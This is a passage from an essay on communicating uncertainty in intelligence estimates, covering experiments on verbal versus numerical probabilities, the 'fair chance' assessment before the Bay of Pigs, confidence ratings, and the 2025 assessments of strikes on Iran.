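Governments can try to close this gap by defining the words, as both yardsticks do. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), tested whether official definitions match how analysts understand the words. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. They used the average ratings to build a new scale, setting the boundary between neighboring phrases where one began to fit better than the other. They then asked 27 British analysts how they understood the same phrases.

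On average, 79 percent of the British analysts' readings fell inside the ranges of the new scale, compared with 53 percent for the American scale and 56 percent for the six-category British scale then in use. For most phrases, though, the British analysts' readings fitted the American scale better than their own country's.

These samples are small, and the American scale did about as well as the new one once Ho and colleagues dropped the phrases at the two extremes. But a leader facing a small chance of disaster needs those phrases. The American scale puts "remote" at 1 to 5 percent, while the percentage that best fitted "remote chance" averaged 23 for the Canadian analysts and 17 for the British. The answers varied widely, so a few very high ones may have pulled up the averages, but that variation is also a reason not to rely on the phrase.

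Giving readers the official table may not help much. Ho and colleagues also studied members of the public who read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The readers had the panel's table in front of them, which defines "very likely" as above 90 percent, for example, but only about a quarter of their best estimates fell inside the official ranges. A scale built from ordinary usage raised this share to between 40 and 50 percent. Professional readers may take more care with a table, but a president with ten minutes to read a paper is unlikely to consult one.

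### Do numbers create an illusion of rigor?

The second claim, that figures would mislead, also has a long history in American intelligence. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate stated that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser noticed that nobody had tested this. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) reports their two experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. The professionals were students at two advanced military education programs, mostly American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials.

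In the first experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against an insurgency. Some got every probability in words, and others got the same probabilities as percentages. In one version of the rescue, ISIS is holding three American aid workers in Syria. They are "likely" to be at a certain compound, and if they are, it is "very likely" that special forces can bring them out alive. There is an "even chance" that American soldiers will be wounded or killed, and the captors will "almost certainly" execute the hostages if the raid fails. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

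Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found no sign that numbers create an illusion of rigor. Such an illusion should make people readier to act, more responsive to both good and bad odds, or less likely to see a need to wait, and the study found none of these effects. Among online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower on average when the odds were given in numbers rather than words. Among 199 of the professionals, who saw only the rescue scenario above, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

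The effect was weaker among the other 208 professionals, who saw all three scenarios. Their support fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance. Of the nine versions they saw between them, only the same rescue scenario showed a clear drop, of 0.92 points. So the evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious comes mostly from one scenario, although two separate groups reacted to it in much the same way. The evidence against numbers making professionals less cautious is broader, since numbers did not consistently raise support in any scenario.

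One possible reason for the drop is that readers can combine numbers more easily than words. The numerical version gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were there and an 80 percent chance that the soldiers would free them if they were. Multiplying the two gives a 52 percent chance of success, only slightly better than even. Readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", and may well conclude that the raid is "likely" to succeed. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser did not test this explanation. They leave open whether the numbers made people weigh the risk more carefully or whether people simply dislike acting on numerical judgments. Confusion seems a poor explanation, because people who saw numbers felt, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

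The experiment has another limit as a test of the British worry. Everyone read in the rescue scenario that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. A warning like that might prevent the illusion, and a bare "65 percent" on a slide might still impress people too much. Since a warning takes only one sentence, this risk is a reason to add one rather than to leave out the number.

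The second experiment tested how people assign odds, and its results were more favorable to the skeptics. Participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. About half answered in percentages, and the rest chose from seven phrases. Those who used percentages were less accurate, with average Brier scores 14 percent worse among the professionals and 11 percent worse among the online participants.

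The cause was overconfidence. Professionals who answered in numbers placed their answers 26 points away from 50 percent on average, compared with 19 points for those who answered in words. The difference may partly reflect how the researchers converted words into numbers for scoring. Someone who picked "remote" may have meant 2 percent, but the term covered everything up to 14 percent. Under two other conversions, the gap among professionals shrank to 6 and 8 percent.

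Weak forecasters accounted for most of the gap. Leaving out the least accurate quarter of participants reduced the gap to 5 percent among the professionals, and in the better half there was no clear difference between words and numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser expect training to reduce the problem, noting that an hour of it has reduced overconfidence in other forecasters. The Canadian analysts described in the previous section, who had used numbers at work for years, were if anything underconfident. An agency that suddenly asked untrained staff for percentages should still expect too many answers near 0 and 100.

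### How much accuracy words lose

Even if every reader understood a phrase perfectly, it would carry less information than a number, because it covers a range. Critics of numbers reply that nobody can judge politics finely enough for this to matter. In a widely used textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. In the depot case, the strike is worth nothing at 60 percent and 5 at 70, but that difference matters only if analysts can really tell 60 percent cases from 70 percent ones.

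*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell into, as though the forecaster had used a phrase and the reader had taken it to mean the midpoint. For instance, a forecast of 72 percent falls under "likely" on the American scale and becomes 67.5 percent. If the detail in the original forecasts had been noise, rounding would not have made them less accurate.

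They also tried coarser scales. One had three levels, because officials often treat "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence as statements of likelihood. Another had two, about as many as a reader can distinguish by whether a statement includes "we assess that". The table shows how much each coarser scale worsened the average Brier score.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | US scale (7 ranges) | 3 levels | 2 levels |
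|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

Superforecasters are people selected for consistently high accuracy, in this case the top 2 percent each year. The very large percentages in their row come mostly from questions they found easy. A forecast of 97 percent for an event that happens scores 0.0009. Rounding it to 83 percent, the middle of the top third of the scale, raises the score to 0.028, which is about thirty times as bad but still good. Superforecasters' median loss was much smaller, at 1.7 percent on the American scale and 55 percent on the three-level scale.

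For most forecasters, the American scale loses very little accuracy, partly because its outer ranges are narrow. A scale with seven equal ranges reduced superforecasters' accuracy by 40 percent on average. The Cipher Brief's writer would probably lose more accuracy by going down to four ranges, and the best analysts would lose the most. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories.

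Kent's "poets", the analysts who prefer words to numbers, may also have less reason to avoid numbers than he thought. Once the researchers allowed for general accuracy, education and skill with numbers did not predict who could make fine distinctions. Practice, working in a team and a single hour of training in probability did.

The study probably understates what a leader loses when advisers use words, because it assumes that everyone reads "likely" as exactly 67.5 percent. Wark's survey and the work by Ho and colleagues show that people read it differently. The tournament's questions closed about 76 days after the average forecast, though, and forecasters looking several years ahead may have less detail to lose by using words.

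### When to use each, and why to give both

A word is enough when every probability it could reasonably mean leads to the same decision. In the previous section, preparing before striking the depot was the best option at any chance of success between about 42 and 77 percent. An adviser could write "likely", which means 55 to 75 percent on the British scale, and the leader would choose correctly without a more precise estimate. Words also suit background judgments that no decision depends on.

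A leader needs a number when the break-even probability falls inside the range a word covers. This is easy to miss when the risk is small and the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an operation gains 20 if all goes well and loses 980 if it sets off a wider war. The leader should go ahead only if the chance of a wider war is below 2 percent. On the American scale, "remote" covers both 1 and 5 percent. At 1 percent the operation is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 980 = 10, and at 5 percent it is worth 19 − 49 = −30.

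Advisers also need numbers when one estimate depends on another, as in the hostage rescue, and when an estimate changes over time. If the chance of an attack rises from 56 to 79 percent in a week, an American analyst can correctly write "likely" in both reports, and the leader may never learn that the chance has risen.

Some people in intelligence services want numbers too. Jackisch (2026), writing at a methodology unit of Germany's foreign intelligence service, assumes in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* that the people who use intelligence need a single usable probability. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian officers and eight analysts. Most found uncertainty hard to think about analytically, but they were open to a system that gives finer estimates for some problems than for others.

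For a decision about war, it is usually best to give both a word and a number, as in "The strike will probably succeed; we put the chance at about 65 percent." Ho and colleagues recommend combining the two because some readers prefer words and others numbers. The combination also answers Kent's complaint about poets among the readers, who can take the general sense from the word while the number makes its meaning precise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues also want analysts to add numbers to their usual language rather than replace it.

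Giving both a word and a number doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Ho and colleagues note that people may take a bare figure to mean "at least" or "at most" that much, so "about" is worth including. Adding "about" also partly addresses the British worry about false precision, as does rounding to the nearest five when the chance isn't close to 0 or 100 percent. Near those extremes, the adviser should preserve small differences, such as that between 1 and 5 percent.

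Kent's case of a 30 percent danger shows why the choice of word still matters. "An attack is unlikely" and "there is a 30 percent chance of an attack" are consistent on both official scales, but the first sounds like reassurance and the second like a warning. An adviser who writes "An attack is unlikely, but there is about a 30 percent chance of one" tells the leader both that an attack is less likely than not and how large the risk is. The figure should be in that sentence and not only in a table at the back, because whoever summarizes the paper for the leader may drop the table. The leader may then misread the phrase, as happened with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs.

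## Getting an estimate to the leader unchanged: the "fair chance" of the Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to review the plan.

### What the Chiefs wrote

A staff group under Brigadier General David Gray did the work, relying mainly on a CIA briefing. After air strikes on Castro's air force, the exiles were to land by sea and parachute near Trinidad, a town on the south coast. They were then to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and spark uprisings. If the Cuban army drove them out, they were to join the guerrillas in the nearby mountains.

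The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their evaluation to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, on 3 February. They gave "a favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success. They thought the air strikes should work if the strikes surprised the Cubans and the CIA was right about Cuban air defenses, and that the landing should work against light opposition. But the exiles had no amphibious training, only 18 of the 826 ground troops handled logistics, and the Chiefs expected supply to fail against moderate, determined resistance. They warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a sizeable uprising or the exiles got substantial reinforcements. The Chiefs knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports, so they asked for officers to inspect the force. They also wanted someone to keep reassessing local support until the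 president decided.

They concluded that, despite these shortcomings, "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success". They added that even if the plan fell short, it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow.

The Chiefs did not define "ultimate success." In an annex, they applied "a fair chance" only to the second task, the beachhead that would spark uprisings. A reader of the summary could easily think the phrase referred to Castro's fall.

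### Gray's odds

*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole 2011), an official history, traces the phrase's origin. Gray's group had concluded that, with complete surprise and total control of the air, the exiles could hold out for four days. Lieutenant General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, wanted an overall judgment and suggested "fair", and Gray agreed. When Wheeler asked for more, Gray calculated the odds of ultimate success as 30 in favor and 70 against. But in a preliminary evaluation for the Chiefs' chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, on 1 February, Wheeler called the plan "basically sound" and left out the odds.

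Friedman and colleagues, citing Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, also give about 30 percent, but say the Chiefs agreed on it among themselves. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* gives 25 percent, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. The five-point difference matters less than who knew the number. If the Chiefs had agreed on it, they withheld it from the president. In Poole's more detailed version, the number went only one level above the man who calculated it, and the Chiefs may never have seen it.

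Gray later said that his group had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". In Kent's table, a 30 percent chance would have been "probably not", which is much harder to mistake for encouragement. In a more recent workshop run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, participants' readings of "a fair chance" ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60.

### How the White House and the CIA saw the chances

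The new administration took the Chiefs' lack of criticism as an endorsement, according to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a 28 January meeting records that McNamara said the CIA should be told its plan was not a good one, and that Lemnitzer agreed. But on 8 February, eleven days later, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy that the Defense Department and the CIA "now feel quite enthusiastic" about the invasion, according to a chronology excerpted by the A-Mark Foundation.

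The CIA used stronger words in the same weeks. Drain, in *Memorandum for the record, January 30*, noted that CIA planners considered the likelihood of success "very high". By success they meant holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government and provide a rationale for using overt military force later. The Chiefs' annex gave a similar task only a fair chance. In mid-February, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, wrote that the exiles had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, a much harder task.

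Kennedy seems to have paid more attention to what would happen if the landing failed than to its odds of success. When he discussed the Chiefs' evaluation with his advisers on 8 February, he focused on the exiles' option of escaping to the mountains, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. This option made the consequences of failure look minor, and a leader who believes they are minor can reasonably accept poor odds.

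### A February estimate for an April plan

On 11 March, Kennedy rejected the Trinidad landing as too conspicuous and asked for a quieter one. Bundy recorded in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 31* that Kennedy already expected to authorize a landing of some kind but believed nobody had yet presented the best plan. The CIA produced three alternatives within days. The Chiefs approved their staff's appraisals of all three on 15 March, after a twenty-minute briefing.

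The Joint Chiefs ranked a landing at the Bay of Pigs, eighty miles west of Trinidad, as the best of three alternatives to the Trinidad plan, but they still preferred Trinidad. Because they referred to Trinidad only as "the basic para-military plan", McNamara thought they preferred the Bay of Pigs. Testimony in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, from a session of the inquiry Kennedy later ordered, suggests that nobody corrected this impression for him at the next day's meeting.

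The Chiefs thought that the exiles could hold out at the Bay of Pigs for several weeks if supplies got through. They also warned that the enemy could seal the exits and that the local population could not give much immediate help. In Poole's summary of their appraisal, they gave no new odds of ultimate success. The exiles had lost their escape route, because swamps surrounded the bay and the mountains were eighty miles away. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. On 8 April, he told his aide Arthur Schlesinger that the plan seemed to have a strong chance of success, and that if things went wrong the men could "melt into the mountains".

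The air plan was weakening as well. An air officer who inspected the exiles' bases in late February put the odds at 85 to 15 against the air strike achieving surprise, and warned that one surviving Cuban plane could sink part or all of the invasion fleet. The Chiefs accepted the inspectors' findings as generally valid, but repeated that the initial assault should succeed. On 15 April, eight bombers attacked Cuban airfields, and photographs confirmed only five aircraft destroyed. The next day, without consulting the Chiefs, Kennedy canceled the strikes planned for the dawn of the landing because Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared they would expose the American role.

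The plan's ultimate success depended on an uprising, but no one had properly estimated how likely one was. A CIA paper of 16 March, held by the National Archives, predicted that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a force that had secured a foothold. In late March, Bissell told Kennedy that the exiles could count on the active support of a quarter of the population but, in Bates and Rosenbloom's account, did not mention the foothold. When the inquiry asked whether anyone had formally estimated the chance of enough uprisings, a witness could only cite counts of Castro's opponents and of potential supporters of the landing. He thought that the exiles would have had to hold the beachhead for about a week to set off adequate uprisings.

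About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's planes sank the ship carrying their reserve ammunition and forced another aground, and some 20,000 Cuban troops closed in. There was no uprising. Two days later the exiles had run out of ammunition, and Castro's forces captured nearly all the survivors.

Between January and April, officials had judged the chances in at least six ways.

| Date in 1961 | Who judged | Landing site | Chance | What success meant |
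|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | CIA planners | Trinidad | "Very high" | Holding on until a provisional government arrived |
| About 1 February | Gray | Trinidad | 30% | "Ultimate success" |
| 3 February | Joint Chiefs | Trinidad | "Fair" | "Ultimate success" |
| Mid-February | Bissell | Trinidad | "Good" | Overthrowing Castro |
| 16 March | Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Chiefs | Bay of Pigs | About 50% | Not specified |
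| April | Bissell | Bay of Pigs | About two in three | Not specified |

### Would a number have stopped the invasion?

People often tell this story to show that a number would have prevented a disaster. Gray nearly believed this himself, and Wyden found him still deeply troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. Friedman and colleagues write that Kennedy resented that his military advisers hadn't expressed their doubts more clearly. Kennedy later told his military aide that he hadn't known enough to ask the right questions, and that the Chiefs hadn't volunteered their opinions as he thought they should.

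A good argument supports Gray's side. According to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, Kennedy asked Bundy twice in early February whether the agencies had settled their differences over Cuba, and he wanted to hear about any that remained. "Fair" from the Chiefs and "good" from Bissell sound like near agreement. If Gray's 30 percent had reached Kennedy, he could have asked Bissell for a figure too, and then why the two differed.

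But Kennedy did hear a number before the invasion, and he still went ahead. On 16 March, he asked Burke about the chances, and Burke said about 50 percent. Gray had given only 30 percent to the Trinidad plan, which the Chiefs considered better than the landing Burke was assessing. A figure given on the spot can evidently be less informative than a vague phrase with careful conditions. We also can't tell from this exchange how Kennedy would have reacted to a much lower figure.

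By March, the operation was also hard to call off. Guatemala's president wanted the exiles out of his country by the end of April, the rainy season was coming, and the CIA expected Castro to receive Soviet jets soon. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, warned Kennedy of a "disposal problem", because if the exiles came to the United States, they would tell everyone what they had been doing. Kennedy told Schlesinger that if he had to get rid of the men, it was much better to "dump them in Cuba".

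The break-even rule counts not acting as zero, so it has to be adjusted when canceling is itself a loss. Suppose that Castro's fall was worth 20 to Kennedy and that a defeat followed by escape to the mountains was a loss of 10. At a 30 percent chance of success, the invasion was worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so he should have canceled it if canceling involved no loss. If canceling was a loss of 4, going ahead was better. But if the exiles had no way to escape and defeat was a loss of 30, the invasion was worth 6 − 21 = −15, and he should have canceled in either case. With these invented values, the same 30 percent supports either decision, so Kennedy needed to know that the mountains were out of reach as much as he needed to know the odds.

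The Chiefs' position also makes it doubtful that a number would have had much effect. They regarded the plan as the CIA's and saw their job as commenting on it. Before a meeting on 4 April, Lemnitzer argued against the Bay of Pigs in a conversation with Thomas Mann, a State Department official. Mann told him that the president had already decided, and Lemnitzer didn't raise the matter with Kennedy. When Kennedy polled his advisers at that meeting, nobody voted no. Burke later told the inquiry that he regretted not insisting on points that had made him uneasy. Officers who hold back objections may also hold back or soften a number, as Wheeler did when he left out Gray's odds.

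A figure of 30 percent in February would therefore probably not have stopped the invasion by itself, especially because Kennedy was approving only further preparations at that point. An updated figure in April, together with the news that the exiles had no escape route, would have been more likely to stop it.

### Keeping the estimate intact

An adviser can protect an estimate by putting the figure, the definition of success, the conditions and the version of the plan in one short passage. Gray's group might have written: "We think this landing has about a 30 percent chance of leading to Castro's fall. This estimate applies to the Trinidad plan of 3 February. Without a large uprising or reinforcements, the Cuban army will eventually destroy the beachhead." Anyone who summarizes the paper should copy the whole passage, because "fair chance" also reached the president without its conditions.

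The passage must also make clear whether the figure already allows for the conditions failing. If Gray meant 30 percent provided that the air strikes achieved surprise, and surprise had only a 15 percent chance, the chance of achieving surprise and then succeeding was 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. If he had already allowed for the likely loss of surprise, the overall chance of success was 30 percent. A leader who reads "about 30 percent, assuming surprise" can't tell which is meant.

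When someone changes the plan in a way that affects a condition, the old estimate should lapse until its owner confirms or replaces it. That should have happened when the landing was moved to the Bay of Pigs, when the escape route was lost, and when Kennedy canceled the dawn strikes. Kennedy had kept the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing, so there was time for a new estimate even late in the planning, although he canceled the dawn strikes after that deadline. When Gray heard about the strikes, he said, "There goes your operation." This was a new estimate from the man who had made the first one, but he gave it to people at CIA headquarters rather than to Kennedy. Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, appealed to Kennedy by telephone before dawn, but he asked for air support and didn't give new odds.

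In June 1961, Kennedy told the Chiefs that he expected their views "direct and unfiltered". An estimate delivered this way passes through fewer people who might reword it, but a leader can still misread the original, as McNamara did with the Chiefs' appraisal in March. The remedy is a read-back, like a pilot repeating an air traffic controller's instructions. After the briefing, the leader says in their own words how likely success is, what would count as success and what will happen if the operation fails. Someone who worked on the estimate should be in the room to correct mistakes.

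Kennedy almost gave a read-back on 8 April, when he described strong odds and an escape to the mountains, but he was speaking to Schlesinger, who hadn't made the estimate. Gray could have corrected both points if he had been willing to contradict the president. A briefer can make contradicting the leader easier by asking for a read-back every time, so that corrections are routine. A read-back won't help when the leader understands the estimate but disagrees with it, or when the briefer shares the leader's mistake.

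## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

A leader can know the probability in an estimate and still not know how far to rely on it. In the earlier example, an analyst gave a 70 percent chance that a depot held missiles, with low confidence because the only source was one defector. Suppose interrogators will question the defector again on Thursday. If the analyst had instead had a month of satellite photographs and two informants who agreed, the analyst might have given the same 70 percent with high confidence and expected to learn little more. A leader who has to decide tonight faces the same odds in both cases. If the strike can wait until Friday, the leader has good reason to wait in the first case, because the questioning could change the estimate, but little reason to wait for more photographs in the second.

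### How speakers merge the two

People easily confuse confidence with likelihood in conversation. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, referred to estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain Pakistani compound as "percentage[s] of confidence". Someone who hears "70 percent confidence" may think that the claim is 70 percent likely to be true or that the evidence for it is fairly good. The confidence an AI system reports can be misread in the same way.

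The same confusion was more serious in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The agencies stated with "high confidence", but without a probability, that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) suggests that the analysts may have thought the claim about 90 percent likely, or they may have thought it only 60 percent likely and used "high confidence" to mean that most of them agreed on that estimate. There was little discussion at the time of which they meant. Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

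Some advisers signal low confidence by widening the range they give around the same midpoint, for example from "50 to 70 percent" to "20 to 100 percent". The wider range may hint that more intelligence would help, but the leader has to guess that.

### The official ratings

US agencies rate confidence as low, moderate or high, and analysts sometimes add "low-to-moderate" and "moderate-to-high". ODNI has described the ratings as reflecting the scope and quality of the information behind a judgment. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council issued fuller guidelines in 2015 and 2017. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser's summary of these guidelines, analysts should consider how much information they have, how good it is, how many sources it comes from, what is missing, whether someone may be deceiving them, and how strong their inferences are.

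Friedman and Zeckhauser find it hard to see how anyone could combine all this on one scale. They also doubt that the number of sources matters in itself, because one conclusive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

British analysts use the same three levels, which they call Analytical Confidence Ratings, but they choose among them with a standard tool that has three criteria. The first is the information base, meaning the sources and information behind the assessment. The second is analytical rigour, or how well the analysts have examined that information. The third is complexity and volatility, which covers features of the subject, such as how fast the situation is changing.

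Analysts could rate their confidence in the depot estimate as low because they have only one defector, because they have never tested the idea that the trucks outside carry fuel, or because the enemy might move the missiles every few nights. The leader would respond to the first problem by asking for more sources, to the second by asking for another day of analysis, and to the third by deciding quickly before the estimate goes out of date. But the leader can't tell from the word "low" which problem applies. British analysts therefore add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. This statement is probably more useful to a leader than the rating.

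### How far the estimate could move

The British guidance mentions that a confidence rating can also show how easily a judgment could change. Friedman and Zeckhauser's earlier article made this the main purpose of stating confidence. They argued that analysts should give one probability and then say how far new information might move it within a set period, such as a month. They called this the estimate's *responsiveness*.

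The depot strike shows why a leader would want to know. If success is worth 20 and failure −30, as before, a strike with probability p of success has an expected value of 50p − 30. Suppose the current estimate of p is 50 percent, and a source's report, due in a week, is equally likely to move it to 80 or 20 percent.

Striking now is worth 50 × 0.5 − 30 = −5. If the leader waits and the estimate rises to 80 percent, the strike is worth 10 and the leader orders it. If the estimate falls to 20 percent, the strike is worth −20, so the leader calls it off and gets zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, before subtracting any harm from the delay. Dropping the idea today is worth zero, so the leader should wait if the harm from the delay is less than 5.

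The gain arises because the source's report could change the leader's choice. If the report could move the estimate only to 55 or 45 percent, the leader would hold back either way, and the report would have no value for this decision.

Analysts can also use responsiveness to check their consistency. The possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to today's estimate. If the analysts think the source is twice as likely to raise the estimate to 80 percent as to lower it to 20, their estimate today should be 60 percent.

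Friedman and Zeckhauser described three situations in which analysts hold the same 70 percent estimate but have different expectations for the next month. The table applies them to the depot, where striking now, with a 70 percent estimate, is worth 5. The last column allows for the risk that the enemy moves the missiles during the month, assuming the leader would find out and lose only the opportunity to strike.

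| What the estimate may become within a month | Value of waiting, if the missiles stay | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the target is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, equally likely | 5 | No chance is low enough |
| 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | 7.5 | 33% |
| 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | 9.5 | 47% |

An agency could attach "low confidence" to all three. But in the first row, the analysts have already used every means of learning more, so the leader gains nothing by waiting, even if the evidence is thin. This is often true of forecasts about distant events. Any estimate of the chance of a war between two great powers within a decade is largely speculation, but another month of study would hardly change it.

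Under the proposal, analysts must forecast how much their own estimates could change. An overconfident analyst will probably understate this, and the leader will then act too early.

### Poor evidence as a warning in itself

In the break-even calculation, a 70 percent chance counts the same whether it comes from a hundred photographs or from a hunch. But many people think a government shouldn't kill people on a hunch, however likely the hunch is to be right. In their 2017 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that this is a separate reason to report confidence.

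One example is President George W. Bush's decision about al-Kibar, a site in Syria where analysts thought the government was building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, briefed Bush in 2007. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons program, but the CIA couldn't find the other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium or any work on a bomb. He therefore gave that judgment with low confidence. In Hayden's account, Bush answered that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike very hard to justify, and that the United States would not attack.

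The case doesn't clearly show whether Bush held off because the evidence was poor or because waiting carried little risk. Analysts believed the reactor, which Israel bombed later that year, was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush could keep watching it. But the reason Hayden recalled Bush giving was about justifying a strike, and a leader who has to defend a strike to allies or the public will be asked for the evidence.

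Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree, and how responsive the estimate is to new information. To test whether officials use all three, they ran an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 points, along with one phrase for each part of confidence. For instance, participants read that analysts had either "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence.

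The officials reacted to every part of the confidence statement. They became more willing to delay when they read that the estimate could change substantially, and this information affected their willingness to delay about twice as much as it affected any of their other answers. The reliability of the evidence most affected whether they thought the decision would be hard to defend in public. Its effect on their support for acting was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

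More surprisingly, officials still wanted to wait when analysts disagreed, even after reading that they would learn little by waiting. When the analysts largely agreed, average support for delay on a seven-point scale was 5.19 if the estimate could change and 4.31 if it could not. When they disagreed, the averages were 5.32 and 5.01. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this preference sensible, but in the depot example such a delay gains nothing and may lose the target.

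In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence on five-point scales. They gave the three parts the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and a quarter of the time the ratings differed by at least three points, which a single rating would have hidden. The forecasters had no special training, so professional analysts could probably distinguish the three parts too. After giving the probability, a briefer needs only two more sentences, one on what the evidence is and one on what could change the estimate and when.

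### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 21 June 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) leaked to the press. According to Nextgov's *US strikes didn't fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025), the agency judged that the strikes had set the nuclear program back by only a few months and had not fully destroyed the underground centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The DIA called the assessment "low confidence" and was still gathering intelligence.

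Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed the report's caveats at a news conference on 26 June, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). The DIA had written the report a day and a half after the strikes, although it needed weeks to collect the data. It had not coordinated with other agencies, had gaps in its information, and based its conclusion on several "linchpin" assumptions. These are all good reasons for a low confidence rating. Most news stories had mentioned the rating, and several experts said it was normal so soon after an attack, according to Military.com's *Effects of US Strikes on Iran Debated as Trump Claims Certain Obliteration* (2025).

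Hegseth, however, used the rating to dismiss the estimate and defend the claim that the strikes had destroyed the program. But low confidence in a setback of a few months is not evidence for a setback of years, since better information could shorten the estimate as well as lengthen it. If the DIA's analysts had expected new evidence to raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already.

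A statement by the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, gave Hegseth a better argument. Ratcliffe cited a "historically reliable and accurate" source for the judgment that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. But that judgment didn't establish how soon Iran could make a bomb, because it might do so with surviving equipment and uranium before it rebuilt Fordow. One source told CBS News that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the strikes, according to The Independent (2025). Hegseth himself acknowledged that "no one's under there able to assess" the damage at Fordow, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2025) reported. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that "we don't grade our own homework" and left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

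On 2 July, the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years, "probably closer to two", according to AFP's *US strikes set back Iran nuclear program by up to two years* (2025). Later intelligence estimates were lower. Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agencies estimated Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards. That is a setback of roughly six months, closer to the DIA's early figure than to the Pentagon's. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May 2026 that the estimate of up to a year had not changed, even after two months of a new war against Iran. Because it is still an estimate, nobody can yet check whether the DIA was right.

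The DIA could have made its caveat harder to misuse by stating how much its estimate might change in either direction. It might have written, "We think the strikes set the program back by a few months. We have not seen the underground halls. Within three weeks, new intelligence could raise this estimate to more than a year or cut it to a few weeks." A critic could still have called the report preliminary, but could not have treated its uncertainty as support for one side.

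The leak also affected Congress's access to intelligence. Banco and Landay reported that Congress briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, in the days after the strikes. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

### A "low confidence" warning in 2026

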